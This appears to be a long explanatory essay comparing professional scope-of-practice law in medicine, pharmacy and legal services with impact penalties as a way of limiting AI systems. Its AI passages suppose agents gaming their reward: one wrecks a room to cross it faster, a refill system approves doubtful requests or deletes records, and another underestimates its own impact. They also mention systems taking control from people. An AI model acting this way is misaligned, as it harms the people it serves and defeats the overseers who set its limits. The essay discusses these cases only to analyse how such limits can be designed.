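# Scope-of-practice rules as a model for limiting what an AI may influence

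## What a scope of practice is and what an impact penalty is

Scope-of-practice rules are laws that set which acts a doctor, nurse, pharmacist, lawyer or therapist may perform, on whom and under whose supervision. Legislatures pass them because these professionals can do serious harm with skills their clients cannot judge. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, have a related worry about capable software. One of their proposals is the impact penalty, which reduces the software's reward in proportion to its own estimate of how much it is changing the world. Both are meant to limit what a capable agent may influence, though they work very differently.

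Pharmacy rules are a clear example of the older method. Suppose a patient in California has a prescription for 10 milligrams of a blood-pressure drug. The pharmacist may dispense that dose, but may not change it to 5 milligrams without the prescriber's prior consent, even if 5 seems better for the patient. *Section 1716* of the California Code of Regulations requires this consent for any departure from a prescription, apart from a separate permission to select the drug product (typically a generic in place of a brand). The requirement applies even if the pharmacist is right about the dose and knows more pharmacology than the prescriber.

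The drug does not determine the answer either. In Ontario, a pharmacist could lower the dose without the call but could not substitute a different drug of similar effect, according to *Pharmacy Connection*, the magazine of the province's pharmacy regulator. In California, a colleague who is also an advanced pharmacist practitioner may adjust the therapy and notify the prescriber afterwards, under *§ 4052.6* of the California statutes. Section 4052 of California's *Business and Professions Code* (2025) allows an ordinary pharmacist to adjust therapy under a standing agreement with a prescriber or on the prescriber's authorization.

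### Licence, scope and standard of care

A licence is the state's permission to practise an occupation. A practice act is the statute that defines certain acts and reserves them for licence holders. In California, for example, section 4051 of the *Business and Professions Code* makes it unlawful, with some exceptions, for anyone but a pharmacist to dispense a prescription.

A scope of practice is the set of acts that a licence holder may lawfully perform, together with any conditions on patients, places, drugs or supervision. For example, a California pharmacist may vaccinate only people aged three or over, and may add missing information to a prescription only if evidence supports the addition and the drug is not a controlled substance.

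Scope differs from competence, and either can be broader than the other. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy (FSBPT) and five other American regulatory bodies point out in *Changes in Healthcare Professions' Scope of Practice*, a guide for legislators, that a physician's legal scope is simply "medicine", although no physician can competently perform all of it. The pharmacist with the 5-milligram tablets has the opposite mismatch, being competent to do something the law doesn't allow. The Center for Health Workforce Studies describes this as a real problem in *Expanding Roles of Health Workers to Meet Patient Needs*, because state laws can stop health workers from doing what they are trained to do.

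Title protection is weaker than a practice act because it reserves a professional name without necessarily reserving the work. In Australia, only people who have completed approved training and registered may call themselves psychologists, according to the Psychology Board of Australia's *Title protection and scope*. In the United Kingdom, *Protecting titles*, a factsheet from the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), lists names such as "art therapist" and "dramatherapist" that only people on the Council's register may use. Someone who is not on the register can do similar work under another name without breaching this kind of rule. According to the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, quoted in the McGill Law Journal article *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, the more a profession can harm society, the more people believe that the state should reserve its services as well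 as its name.

Scope of practice limits what a pharmacist may do, and a separate rule, the standard of care, governs how well they must do it. Section 4051 of the California Code defines that standard as the care that a sensible, careful licensed pharmacist with a comparable background, workplace and means would take in the same circumstances. A pharmacist who puts the wrong tablets in the bottle has acted within scope but fallen below the standard of care.

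The reverse case is more instructive for thinking about AI. The Alberta College of Pharmacy gives examples of changes that pharmacists there make without authority. In one, a physician has verbally told a patient to work up to a larger dose. The patient has done so, and the pharmacist renewing the prescription updates the instructions to match. The new label is accurate and the physician agrees with the dose. But a renewal must repeat the prescription as the prescriber originally wrote it, so a pharmacist who lacks the additional authorization to prescribe has exceeded their scope, whether or not the change causes harm.

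Regulators usually start with whether an activity is within scope. In *Framework for Decision-Making Nursing Practice Activities*, a chart for nurses on the Massachusetts government's website, the nurse first describes the activity and then checks whether the practice act or the board's regulations prohibit it. If they do, the nurse stops. The nurse considers what a reasonable and prudent colleague would do only several steps later, after education and documented competence.

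The separation is less clean than the chart suggests, and a recent change in California has blurred it further. The state used to make pharmacists follow detailed protocols for certain services. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Board of Pharmacy Policy Statement* (2025) explains that a new law replaced those protocols with the general standard of care from January 2026. Each pharmacist now decides whether their own training and setting are good enough for services such as supplying contraception, and the Board does not intend to issue guidance on how to perform them. Section 4051 also authorizes pharmacists to provide these services only if they meet the standard, so providing one carelessly is arguably also unauthorized.

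A committee of the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) went further in March 2026. The draft model law in NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation* (2026) would have a pharmacist check whether a law expressly prohibits an action, whether the action fits the pharmacist's training, and whether it meets the standard of care. This approach would rely much less on the list of acts and more on professional judgment, but an express prohibition would still apply however skilled the pharmacist is.

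### The side-effect problem

Impact penalties address a problem caused by incomplete instructions. Designers give an AI system a goal and a way of scoring progress towards it. The system looks for whatever scores best, which may change things that nobody thought to mention. In an example from the community forum LessWrong, an AI earns reward for crossing a room, and earns more for arriving sooner. It scores highest by sprinting, which makes a huge mess on the way. The designers cared about the state of the room but left it out of the score, and a longer list of things to leave alone would cover only what they foresaw.

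For years this problem arose mostly in toy worlds. In 2026 AI systems send messages and make purchases from people's accounts, edit business records and, in Utah's pilot programmes, renew prescriptions. Suppose a clinic tells such a system to clear its backlog of refill requests. The system could do so by approving doubtful requests or by deleting requests that only look like duplicates. A scope of practice would address this by specifying which requests the system may approve and which records it may edit or delete.

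An impact penalty changes the reward instead. The designers leave the goal as it is and subtract from the reward in proportion to how much the system estimates it has changed the world, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened had it done nothing. A sprint that wrecks the furniture then scores lower than a slower path around it, even if no one specified that furniture matters. The penalty is attractive because it is supposed to cover things that nobody listed. But it depends on a definition of "impact" that a computer can apply and that matches what people care about, and finding one has proved hard. LessWrong's summary cites theorems suggesting that gaining power tends to help with a wide range of goals, and some researchers hope that a good measure of impact would also discourage very capable systems from taking control away from people.

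### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

*Understanding Institutional Diversity*, by the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2005), sorts rules into seven types by the part of a situation each one governs. A licence requirement is a boundary rule in this scheme because it determines who may enter a position. Two other types matter most for comparing professional law with impact penalties.

Choice rules specify what a person in a given position must, must not or may do at a particular point. One of Ostrom's examples is a power-plant employee who may not open a turbine unless the water is above a minimum level. Scope rules specify which outcomes people must, must not or may bring about, but not how they do so. Ostrom and Basurto (2011), in *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change*, give the example of a limit on the pollutants in a smokestack, which a factory can meet with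 a filter, a cleaner fuel or shorter hours.

The terms are confusing because a professional "scope of practice" consists mostly of what Ostrom calls choice rules, while her "scope rules" resemble an impact penalty. It is easier to call these action rules and outcome rules. California's rule on doses is an action rule because it forbids changing the prescription, whether the patient would end up better or worse. An impact penalty is an outcome rule because it depends on how far the world ends up from the baseline, not on which action the system takes.

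An impact penalty discourages outcomes without forbidding any, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. On a strict reading of Ostrom's scheme, that makes it a payoff rule, the type that attaches rewards and penalties to what people do or bring about. It still targets outcomes, which is what matters for the comparison. The line between act and outcome, however, depends partly on where one divides the chain of events. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) applied Ostrom's types to hospital teams in England and Wales and counted national treatment guidance among the scope rules, because it narrows the range of treatments a team can arrive at. One could as easily call the choice of a treatment an action.

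Ostrom thought outcome rules suit cases where watching what people do is difficult or intrusive, and that businesses that dislike regulation may accept them more readily because they can still choose their methods. Yet Ostrom found far fewer of them in practice. One likely reason, which Ostrom offered tentatively, is that regulators find it harder to measure performance than to determine whether someone took a forbidden action. Ostrom was writing about human regulators. Software can easily count some changes, such as altered files, but it is much less clear whether it can identify which ones matter.

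Ostrom also described the defaults: people may take any physically possible action if no rule covers actions, and may affect any state of the world they physically can if no rule covers outcomes. A practice act reverses the default on actions for the work it reserves, so nobody may dispense without legal permission. The designers of the room-crossing AI left the default on outcomes in place, probably without noticing it.

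### What is limited, who sets the limit and who measures

Arguments about limits on AI often conflate three questions: whether the limit applies to acts or to effects, whether someone outside the system sets the limit or the system works it out, and who determines, in a given case, whether the system stayed within it. The answers can vary independently, as the smokestack example shows.

| | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Who measures compliance |
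|---|---|---|---|
| California's rule on changing a prescription | Acts | The state board, under powers from the legislature | The state board |
| A limit on smokestack pollutants | Effects | A regulator | The plant or the regulator, with instruments |
| An impact penalty | Effects | Designers choose the measure and its weight; the system works out what that means in each case | The system |

So an objection to impact penalties may apply to only one column. Someone who distrusts a system's own estimates could still favour a limit on effects if an outsider measured them. A designer can also have software check its own actions against a list that a regulator wrote, which would keep the limit on acts and the outside author but not the outside judge.

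Who measures compliance can matter a great deal even when everyone agrees on the rule. Since January 2026, only the California State Board of Pharmacy may determine that a pharmacist or pharmacy has violated the state's pharmacy law. The Board's newsletter, *The Script* (2026), recounts that the Board asked for this exclusive power because pharmacy benefit managers (companies that handle drug claims for insurers) and other payers were taking back payments over potential technical violations that the Board had never found. These payers had a financial interest in finding violations.

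By contrast, an AI system that computes its own penalty keeps more reward when its estimate of its impact is low. Professionals judge themselves too, as California's pharmacists now do when they decide whether their training is sufficient, but a board can review the decision later. A written record helps with that review. When a Texas pharmacist changes the strength of a drug on the state's official prescription form, the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *FAQ on Changes to CII RXs* requires the physician's verbal permission and a note on the prescription recording the change, who allowed it and the pharmacist's initials. An inspector can read that note years later. An impact estimate inside a running program leaves no such record unless the designers make the program save one.

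## Defining the permitted acts in medicine

American legislatures mostly define medicine very broadly, reserve it to physicians, and then allow other professions to do parts of it. Florida Statutes' *Medical Practice* (2023) covers diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any physical or mental condition. The Texas definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, includes treatment "by any system or method", so inventing a new therapy doesn't exempt anyone from the law.

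The *Utah Medical Practice Act* goes further, covering anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a condition "physical or mental, real or imaginary", or who attempts to. The patient must be in Utah, but the practitioner can be elsewhere, and a diagnosis counts even if it is based on information that someone else supplied. A person who is not a physician also practises medicine by directing a physician to withhold or alter care that the physician has ordered, which would seem to include a hospital manager who overrules a treatment. The main clause covers acts by "an individual" using "any means or instrumentality", which plainly includes a person who diagnoses with software. It is less clear whether it includes software that diagnoses without a person.

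The definition is broad because a list of medical acts would leave people free to sell any treatment that wasn't on it. It also places few limits on physicians. In *Lewis v. State* (Texas, 1913), the court explained that once someone has passed the examination, "the treatment of disease is left to his judgment". The standard of care is the main day-to-day restraint on physicians.

Read literally, these definitions would also mean that most nurses and dentists practise medicine without a licence, so the statutes need exceptions. Utah's main exception excludes conduct "performed in accordance with a license issued under another chapter". Those other chapters therefore define in detail what each profession may do, and a nurse who goes beyond the nursing chapter risks practising medicine without a licence.

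In 2025, the Wisconsin Legislature amended the state's nursing law to license advanced practice registered nurses (APRNs), a group that includes nurse practitioners, midwives and nurse anaesthetists. Most applicants need a graduate education for practice in "one of the 4 recognized roles" and a current national certification. This part of the law relies on what the nurse has studied and doesn't list permitted acts.

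### Lists of procedures and drugs

The simplest way to limit what a profession may do is to list procedures. In Utah, a licence from another chapter does not automatically cover "ablative" procedures, which are expected to remove or destroy living tissue, for instance with certain lasers. To perform them for cosmetic purposes, a practitioner needs a scope of practice that includes surgery. Such a list is useful because a clinic owner or an inspector can look up whether a practitioner may perform a procedure.

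The disadvantage is that someone has to keep the list current. Utah's definition of an ablative procedure excluded hair removal and fat freezing but did not mention laser tattoo removal, so the legislature had to amend the statute to exclude that too, with effect from January 2026.

A drafter can also list what a profession may not do. The *Practice of Medicine* provision of the Texas Occupations Code bars physical therapists from using their licence as a basis for diagnosing diseases.

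A formulary defines which drugs a practitioner may prescribe. As of September 2024, the Utah Administrative Code's *Prescription of Drugs or Devices by a Pharmacist* let pharmacists prescribe from four groups: drugs that prevent HIV infection, hormonal contraceptives, products for quitting tobacco, and naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The pharmacist must first assess the patient's health, allergies and current medication, then notify the patient's usual provider within five business days and keep a record of that notice for five years.

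Formularies suit pharmacists because pharmacists know drugs well but don't usually diagnose. Nothing on Utah's list requires them to work out why a patient is ill. A formulary is also easy to turn into software, and Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal use one.

Drafters can attach other limits to a drug. *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026), a survey of state law, reports that a Georgia law lets APRNs and physician assistants prescribe the opioids hydrocodone or oxycodone, but only as an emergency five-day supply for adults.

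### Limits by patient, condition and setting

New Jersey's law of March 2026 combines several kinds of limits. It frees some advanced practice nurses from the "joint protocol", a written agreement with a physician that the state otherwise requires. The New Jersey Senate Judiciary Committee's *Statement to Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 2996* (2026) sets out the main conditions. The nurse must have more than 5,000 hours of advanced practice and provide primary or behavioural health care, and the exemption does not extend to general obstetrics. Brach Eichler's *Governor Sherrill Signs Law Granting Independent Practice Authority* (2026) explains that the enacted law also requires an approved population focus, such as paediatrics or women's health.

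Limiting a scope by condition lets the nurse provide all of a patient's care for that condition, from diagnosis to follow-up, without checking each step against a list. But patients' conditions change, so a nurse who manages someone's diabetes under this law has to notice when a pregnancy moves part of the care into obstetrics.

Lobbying, as well as clinical judgement, can affect where these lines are drawn. The original bill covered all advanced practice nurses and would have let nurse anaesthetists work independently after 24 months or 2,400 hours. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026) credits its state society's lobbying for the removal of anaesthesia from the bill.

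A few states let psychologists with additional medical training prescribe, but only psychiatric drugs, which limits them by the purpose of the drug. Illinois's 2014 law also excluded patients under 17 or over 65 and pregnant patients, presumably because other health problems are more likely to complicate their treatment.

Rules that limit where an act may be done rely on controls the place already has. *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that an APRN in the state who uses invasive techniques to manage pain must work with a pain medicine physician, unless the nurse works in a hospital or hospital clinic or holds hospital privileges. A hospital decides whom to trust with such procedures and has help nearby when they go wrong. In California, according to Quarles' *Expanding APRN Authority*, a law firm's summary, nurse practitioners can at first work without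 standardized procedures only in approved group settings. They become eligible to do so elsewhere after three years or 4,600 hours.

A setting is only a rough guide to a practitioner's skill, though. The same nurse is just as skilled in a clinic 60 miles from the nearest hospital, where patients may have nobody else to see.

### Supervision, delegation and supervised hours

A collaboration agreement lets the people who work together settle the details. Under the Utah Code's *Pharmacy Practice Act*, pharmacists and prescribers can sign a written agreement that allows the pharmacist to perform certain functions "under certain specified conditions or limitations". A cardiologist could let an experienced pharmacist adjust doses within a set range and give a new colleague less freedom, a level of detail that no legislature could write into law.

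A physician can delegate a task from their own scope to someone who may have no independent authority to do it. This works well for routine tasks because the physician can match the task to the helper and remains answerable for the choice. The Utah medical act, for example, describes a set of tasks that unlicensed medical assistants may perform. Physician assistants traditionally depended on delegation too, although some states now let experienced ones practise independently.

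That last change usually requires the practitioner to work under supervision or in collaboration for a fixed period before working alone. Wisconsin, according to Reynolds, requires 3,840 clinical hours as a registered nurse, then another 3,840 as an APRN with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months.

Supervised hours are meant to let someone catch a beginner's mistakes without restricting the practitioner for an entire career. Any particular number of hours is harder to justify. Phillips lists practice periods for nurse practitioners that range from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas, and nurses in Arkansas probably don't need eight times as long to learn the work.

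Bargaining probably explains much of the variation in required hours. A 2026 Utah bill would have required 6,000 hours of nursing experience for a nurse practitioner's licence. Legislators cut the figure to 2,000 and then to zero within one session, according to *APRN Legislative Updates* by Livanos (2026), who directs government affairs at the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. Hours also measure exposure rather than skill, so a nurse can meet a 3,840-hour requirement while learning bad habits.

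*Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) reports that 27 states and Washington, D.C. gave nurse practitioners full practice authority as of July 2026, a count from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP). Under the definition in AANP's *State Practice Environment*, state law must let all nurse practitioners diagnose, treat and prescribe under the sole authority of the nursing board. A state can require a period of supervised hours and still qualify. New Jersey's law appears not to qualify because it covers only some nurses.

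Wisconsin's law took effect on 1 September, after that count. Wisconsin could become the 28th full-practice state, but AANP classes a state as "reduced practice" if it limits the setting of any element of a nurse practitioner's work, and Wisconsin's pain rule arguably does that. Livanos notes that the federal government uses AANP's map of these classifications when it scores states for a $50 billion rural health programme, and New Jersey could lose funds if it does not enact full practice authority by the end of 2027.

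### Who may renew, change or start a blood-pressure drug in Utah

Suppose a patient in Utah takes a blood-pressure drug that is not a controlled substance. A physician may renew it, change the dose or start a different drug. A nurse practitioner may do the same without a physician's involvement, since Medicus' *What States Can Nurse Practitioners Practice Independently?* lists Utah as a full-practice state. A physician assistant may also prescribe, but at the start of 2026 needed 10,000 hours of practice to do so independently. As introduced, the Utah bill that Livanos describes would have reduced this to 8,500 hours.

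If a prescription has refills left, the pharmacist simply dispenses them. Since 6 May 2026, a prescription in Utah lasts two years from its date of issue (Simpson, 2026, *Utah Legislative Update 2026*).

If no refills remain, the Utah Code's *Emergency refills* provision allows a pharmacist to give an emergency refill under certain conditions. These include that the patient is currently using the drug, the prescriber is not promptly available, the refill is in the interest of the patient's health, and the pharmacy has not already given an emergency refill on the same prescription. For insulin, the Utah Administrative Code's *Insulin Prescription and Diabetes Supplies* allows a pharmacist to refill an exhausted prescription with up to 60 days' supply.

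To lower a dose from 10 milligrams to 5, a pharmacist needs either the prescriber's consent or a collaboration agreement that covers the change. Starting a drug became easier in 2026, when a bill from the Utah Legislature added "initiating therapy" to the definition of these agreements. The 2025 definition covered managing drug therapy and preventing disease. Pharmacists still cannot start a blood-pressure drug on their own authority, because these drugs are not on the formulary.

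| | Renew | Change the dose | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse practitioner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physician assistant | Yes, but independently only after enough hours | Same | Same |
| Pharmacist with a collaboration agreement | If the agreement covers it | If the agreement covers it | If the agreement covers it, since May 2026 |
| Pharmacist without one | Remaining refills, or one emergency refill | Only with the prescriber's consent | Only on a prescriber's order |

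Two equally skilled pharmacists at the same counter could have different scopes because only one has signed an agreement. An inspector would need to see that agreement as well as the statute to know whether a dose change was lawful.

### Closed lists and open standards

Utah combines a formulary, which is a closed list, with an open standard. The Utah Code's *Prescription of drugs or devices by a pharmacist* allows a pharmacist to prescribe a drug only if the state has designated it by rule and prescribing it is within the pharmacist's "training and experience". A pharmacist therefore cannot prescribe an unlisted drug, however expert they are, or a listed drug they never learned to prescribe.

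Closed lists make clear what is permitted, but they go out of date because new drugs and new evidence arrive faster than the lists are updated. Utah adopted the guidance for its four groups of drugs in September 2021, and three years later the rule still named the same four, despite a requirement to review the guidance every two years. In 2026 the legislature added epinephrine (the emergency treatment for severe allergic reactions) and vaccines.

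Phillips reports that New Mexico, by contrast, no longer requires nurse practitioners to submit a formulary and lets them prescribe any medication within their scope. Quarles writes that California's most independent nurse practitioners must stay within their "education, training, and national certification". Under a standard like this, a nurse practitioner who learns to use a new drug can begin prescribing it without new legislation.

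A standard based on the nurse's training is much harder to enforce than a list of permitted acts. An inspector can check a prescription against a list, but applying the standard requires the nurse's training records and quite possibly an expert. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether general training in family medicine covers blood pressure that three drugs have failed to control. The nurse also has to judge first whether her training is sufficient, and people who are poorly trained in a subject often have trouble recognizing it. Cautious practitioners may refuse work that they could do well.

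A list seems better when the acts are few, mistakes are serious and nobody has yet tested the practitioner's judgment. A standard makes more sense for a profession whose work is too varied to list, provided outsiders can check what its members have learned.

### Gaps, overlaps and supervision on paper

Missing words in Utah's collaboration agreements left a typical gap. Before May 2026, a prescriber could let a pharmacist manage a patient's blood pressure but had no clear power to let the pharmacist choose the first drug. Gaps also arise between laws. Wisconsin now lets qualified nurse practitioners work without a collaborating physician, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, covers their services only when they collaborate with one. Reynolds notes that it is unclear whether Wisconsin's new law satisfies that rule. If it does not, a nurse practitioner could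 lawfully treat a Medicare patient and not be paid.

Overlaps are harder to avoid, because a definition of medicine as broad as Utah's includes much of what every other health profession does. Utah's medical act defines diagnosis to include examining someone "in any manner" to find the nature or extent of a physical condition, which a physical therapist does when testing a stiff knee. The Texas ban on diagnosing diseases would make little sense under that definition, so it depends on a narrower meaning of "diagnosing" or "disease".

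Most medical practice acts include a clause that lets other licensed professionals perform medical acts within their own scope. Livanos describes a 2026 Missouri bill that would have added the condition that a physician remain "actively involved" for each patient and primarily responsible for diagnosis and treatment. This short addition to the definition of medicine would have imposed supervision on every other profession without amending any of their own statutes. The bill had not received a hearing when Livanos gave an update later that spring.

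Supervision that exists only on paper may be the most serious failure, because the statute looks protective. A physician can sign the agreement the law requires and never look at a chart. Phillips found that nurses in several states struggled to find supervisors, especially in rural areas, and that some physicians charged high fees. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns against such requirements, objects that nurses have to pay physicians to treat patients they are already qualified to treat.

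New Jersey ran something close to a test of these restrictions when it waived its joint protocols in 2020 because of the pandemic. It did not fully restore them until April 2026. Many other states also granted waivers. Livanos cites a study of disciplinary records in 27 states that found no rise in discipline against advanced practice nurses, and concludes that the restrictions are not tied to patient safety.

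That claim is too strong because boards mostly learn of problems through complaints, many errors never lead to one, and the pandemic changed much else in health care at the same time. The nursing boards' council also recommends full practice authority, so it is not a neutral party. Still, we would expect this result if many of the agreements had little effect on how nurses worked. The result does not show whether closer supervision would help. Trials of nurse-led care are better evidence on that question.

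A drafter who wants real supervision has to specify what the supervisor does, such as reviewing a certain number of charts each month or answering calls within a set time. Wisconsin requires a physician to be immediately available, which is more demanding than requiring a signature. But the form nurses submit to the board documents their hours, and a nurse could complete all 3,840 without ever calling the physician.

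## Defining legal advice and who may give it

A New Yorker sued over a debt can answer with a one-page form from the state, ticking boxes next to the defences that apply, such as that the creditor sued too late. Anyone may publish a guide that explains every box, but a person without a law licence who tells a particular defendant which boxes to tick is practising law illegally, even if the help is free and comes straight from the guide.

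Most medical limits apply to acts that are easy to tell apart from conversation, such as writing a prescription or performing surgery. Legal advice consists only of words, and the same words can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Law is therefore the closer model for a chatbot, which often only answers questions.

### Advice for a particular person

American states did not always reserve legal work for lawyers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right. Early restrictions elsewhere mainly applied to unlicensed people who represented others in court. In the late 1800s, corporations began competing with lawyers for legal work outside court, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from selling legal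 services.

Most states now ask whether someone is applying the law to another person's situation. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-1001. General definition*, which is typical, covers applying legal principles and judgment to another person's "circumstances or objectives" when this requires a lawyer's knowledge and skill. Its examples include paid advice to someone who relies on the adviser, and choosing or completing legal documents for others. Under this test, telling a tenant how much notice landlords must give is general information, but telling her that the notice she received is invalid is legal advice.

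The words "another person" leave people free to represent themselves, and the reference to circumstances exempts books. The requirement of a lawyer's skill is less helpful, because the two sides are usually arguing about whether a task needs a lawyer.

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct that states can adopt for their lawyers. Its Model Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to practise where they have no licence or to help anyone else practise illegally. The official comment on the rule leaves each state to define the practice of law. It also lets lawyers delegate work to assistants if they supervise it and remain responsible for it. A paralegal can therefore draft a client's will under a lawyer's supervision, but not independently.

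In 2002 the ABA proposed a national definition much like Nebraska's. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, objected in their *Comments on the American Bar Association's Proposed Model Definition* (2002). They thought the definition could cover tenants' associations that explain renters' rights, accountants who interpret tax law, and employees who tell their employer what safety rules require. They also cited evidence from New Jersey that home buyers who hired lawyers paid about $350 less where non-lawyers commonly handled sales.

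The agencies knew of no evidence that this competition harmed consumers. That is limited reassurance, because people who can't judge legal work may never learn that theirs was bad. Still, the examples show how much ordinary help the definition would have covered. In 2003 the ABA settled for recommending that each state write its own definition based on the same idea, according to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Proposal on the definition of the practice of law in Massachusetts* (2004). The official comment to Texas's *Rule 5.05 Unauthorized Practice of Law* admits that definitions are often "so broad as to be meaningless".

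### Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom

Software made the test harder to apply because a program written for everybody can still respond to one person's facts. Quicken Family Lawyer, sold in the 1990s, helped people write wills and contracts at home. It asked questions, chose a form based on the answers and produced a customized document, according to PastPaperHero's summary of *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*. Government Technology reported that Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, appeared in the program to guide users through the steps.

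In January 1999, a federal judge in Dallas ruled that selling Parsons Technology's legal software in Texas was the practice of law, and the court later banned its sale there. The state's definition reached any work that calls for a lawyer's knowledge or skill, and it gave the drafting of wills as an example. While the publisher's appeal was pending, the Texas legislature exempted software that states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice, and the Fifth Circuit then lifted the ban (*The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, 1999).

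The new condition is easy for developers to follow, but it regulates only the label, not what the program does. Quicken Family Lawyer already showed new users a notice advising them to consult an attorney. If the program chose the wrong form for someone's will, the amendment would not reduce the harm.

Customers who had bought legal documents from the website LegalZoom brought a similar claim in a Missouri class action (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom*, 2019). Missouri already let companies sell blank forms, but LegalZoom went further. Its software turned a customer's answers into the text of a document, which employees then checked for spelling and consistency.

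A federal court in Missouri saw "little or no difference" between LegalZoom's questionnaire service and a lawyer who interviews a client and drafts a document from the answers (quoted in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2011). It refused to rule for LegalZoom before trial, and the parties settled. The comparison is persuasive about the customer's experience, but it is incomplete because a questionnaire can only follow the branches its writers foresaw, while a lawyer can notice that a client is asking the wrong question.

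The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield pointed out in Truth on the Market's *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law* (2011) that Missouri's courts claim the exclusive power to decide what counts as legal business. The state's legislature therefore could not have rescued LegalZoom as Texas's rescued Quicken, even if it thought cheap documents would help small businesses.

North Carolina's legislature reached a more demanding compromise in 2016, after the state's own long dispute with LegalZoom. It exempted interactive document websites on several conditions, including that a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed the templates and that the provider doesn't disclaim liability. These conditions at least address the quality of the documents and who is liable if they are defective. They suit fixed templates much better than a chatbot that composes a new answer each time.

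### England's short list

England and Wales reserve far less legal work. *Legal Services Act 2007, Section 12* lists six reserved activities: appearing before a court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property and court documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* confirms that giving legal advice is not one of them. Parliament provided a procedure for adding activities to the list.

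A separate statute restricts immigration advice, but on most subjects anyone may give legal advice, paid or unpaid. Falsely claiming to be a barrister is a crime, so the system relies on title protection for some of the work it doesn't reserve.

| | New York | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a guide to defences against debt claims | Anyone | Anyone |
| Telling one defendant which defence to use | Lawyers, or people they supervise | Anyone |
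| Starting a court claim for someone else | Lawyers, or people they supervise | Authorized people, or people they supervise |

The English list is easier to apply because most items are formal steps that a court or registry can see. It also has odd gaps. Preparing the papers to administer a dead person's estate is reserved but writing the will is not, even though a mistake in a will may come to light only after its author has died and can't correct it.

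Even a short list needs interpretation. In 2025 a High Court judge held that unqualified staff in law firms could assist a solicitor with litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision, which threatened the way many firms and law centres worked. The Court of Appeal reversed this in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), holding that staff may carry out any of the tasks if an authorized person supervises them properly and keeps responsibility. For some work, proper supervision means approving each step in advance, while for routine work regular meetings and checks on a sample may be enough.

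The judges said that starting a claim and serving formal documents count as conducting litigation, and that advising on a case, gathering evidence and writing to the other side probably don't. They did not settle exactly which acts count. The case concerned people, but the reasoning about supervision is close to what England's legal regulator had already required of a firm that runs on AI.

### Garfield Law

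Garfield Law helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how it works. The customer uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor seems solvent, then drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, it drafts a response. It can later issue a claim and prepare the documents for trial.

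The Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, authorized the firm in spring 2025 after eight months of discussions. It barred the system from proposing relevant case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. Garfield may take a step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Claims received closer oversight during the launch.

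The ban on case law is a well-chosen limit. It covers a type of output with a known failure, and a developer can test fairly easily whether a draft cites a case. However, customers won't learn from Garfield about precedents that would help them.

Client approval stops the system from suing someone the customer doesn't want to sue, but it is much less useful against legal mistakes, which a plumber chasing an invoice is unlikely to spot. The firm relies on lawyers to catch those. Its co-founder Philip Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that a lawyer checks the documents that language models help to write, but that lawyers now change these so rarely that the human check may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Young has an interest in that being true, and a reviewer who rarely finds an error may have stopped looking hard.

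Accounts differ on whether Garfield gives legal advice. Legal Futures reports that it advises users on "whether they have a claim". The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* notes that the firm's website disclaims advice on the merits of a case. Checking a particular invoice against the time limit for suing would be legal advice under Nebraska's test. In England, whether the work counts as legal advice matters little, because advice on debts isn't reserved and the firm is authorized for the reserved part of its work.

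In February 2026 the SRA authorized a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that LawFairy follows fixed decision paths and doesn't generate text, though Thomas groups it with Garfield as an AI firm. The fixed paths make its answers repeatable, but the lawyer Sönke Lund warned in Thomas's article that such a system could miss an exception nobody had encoded.

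### Narrower licences in America

Some American states have tried to create a role between lawyer and layperson. In 2012, Washington's Supreme Court introduced limited licence legal technicians, who could advise clients and prepare documents in family law without a lawyer's supervision. In 2020 the court voted to close the programme to new entrants because it cost too much to run for the small number of people interested. Candidates needed substantial coursework and thousands of hours of supervised experience for a licence in one field. The closure is therefore evidence that a narrow licence can take too much work to earn, but we can infer little from it about whether the technicians gave bad advice.

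Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners may handle a somewhat wider range of work, covering certain family, eviction and small debt cases. These subject limits are fairly practical for human practitioners, because someone who has handled evictions for years can recognize when a tenant's real problem is bankruptcy and refer the tenant to a lawyer.

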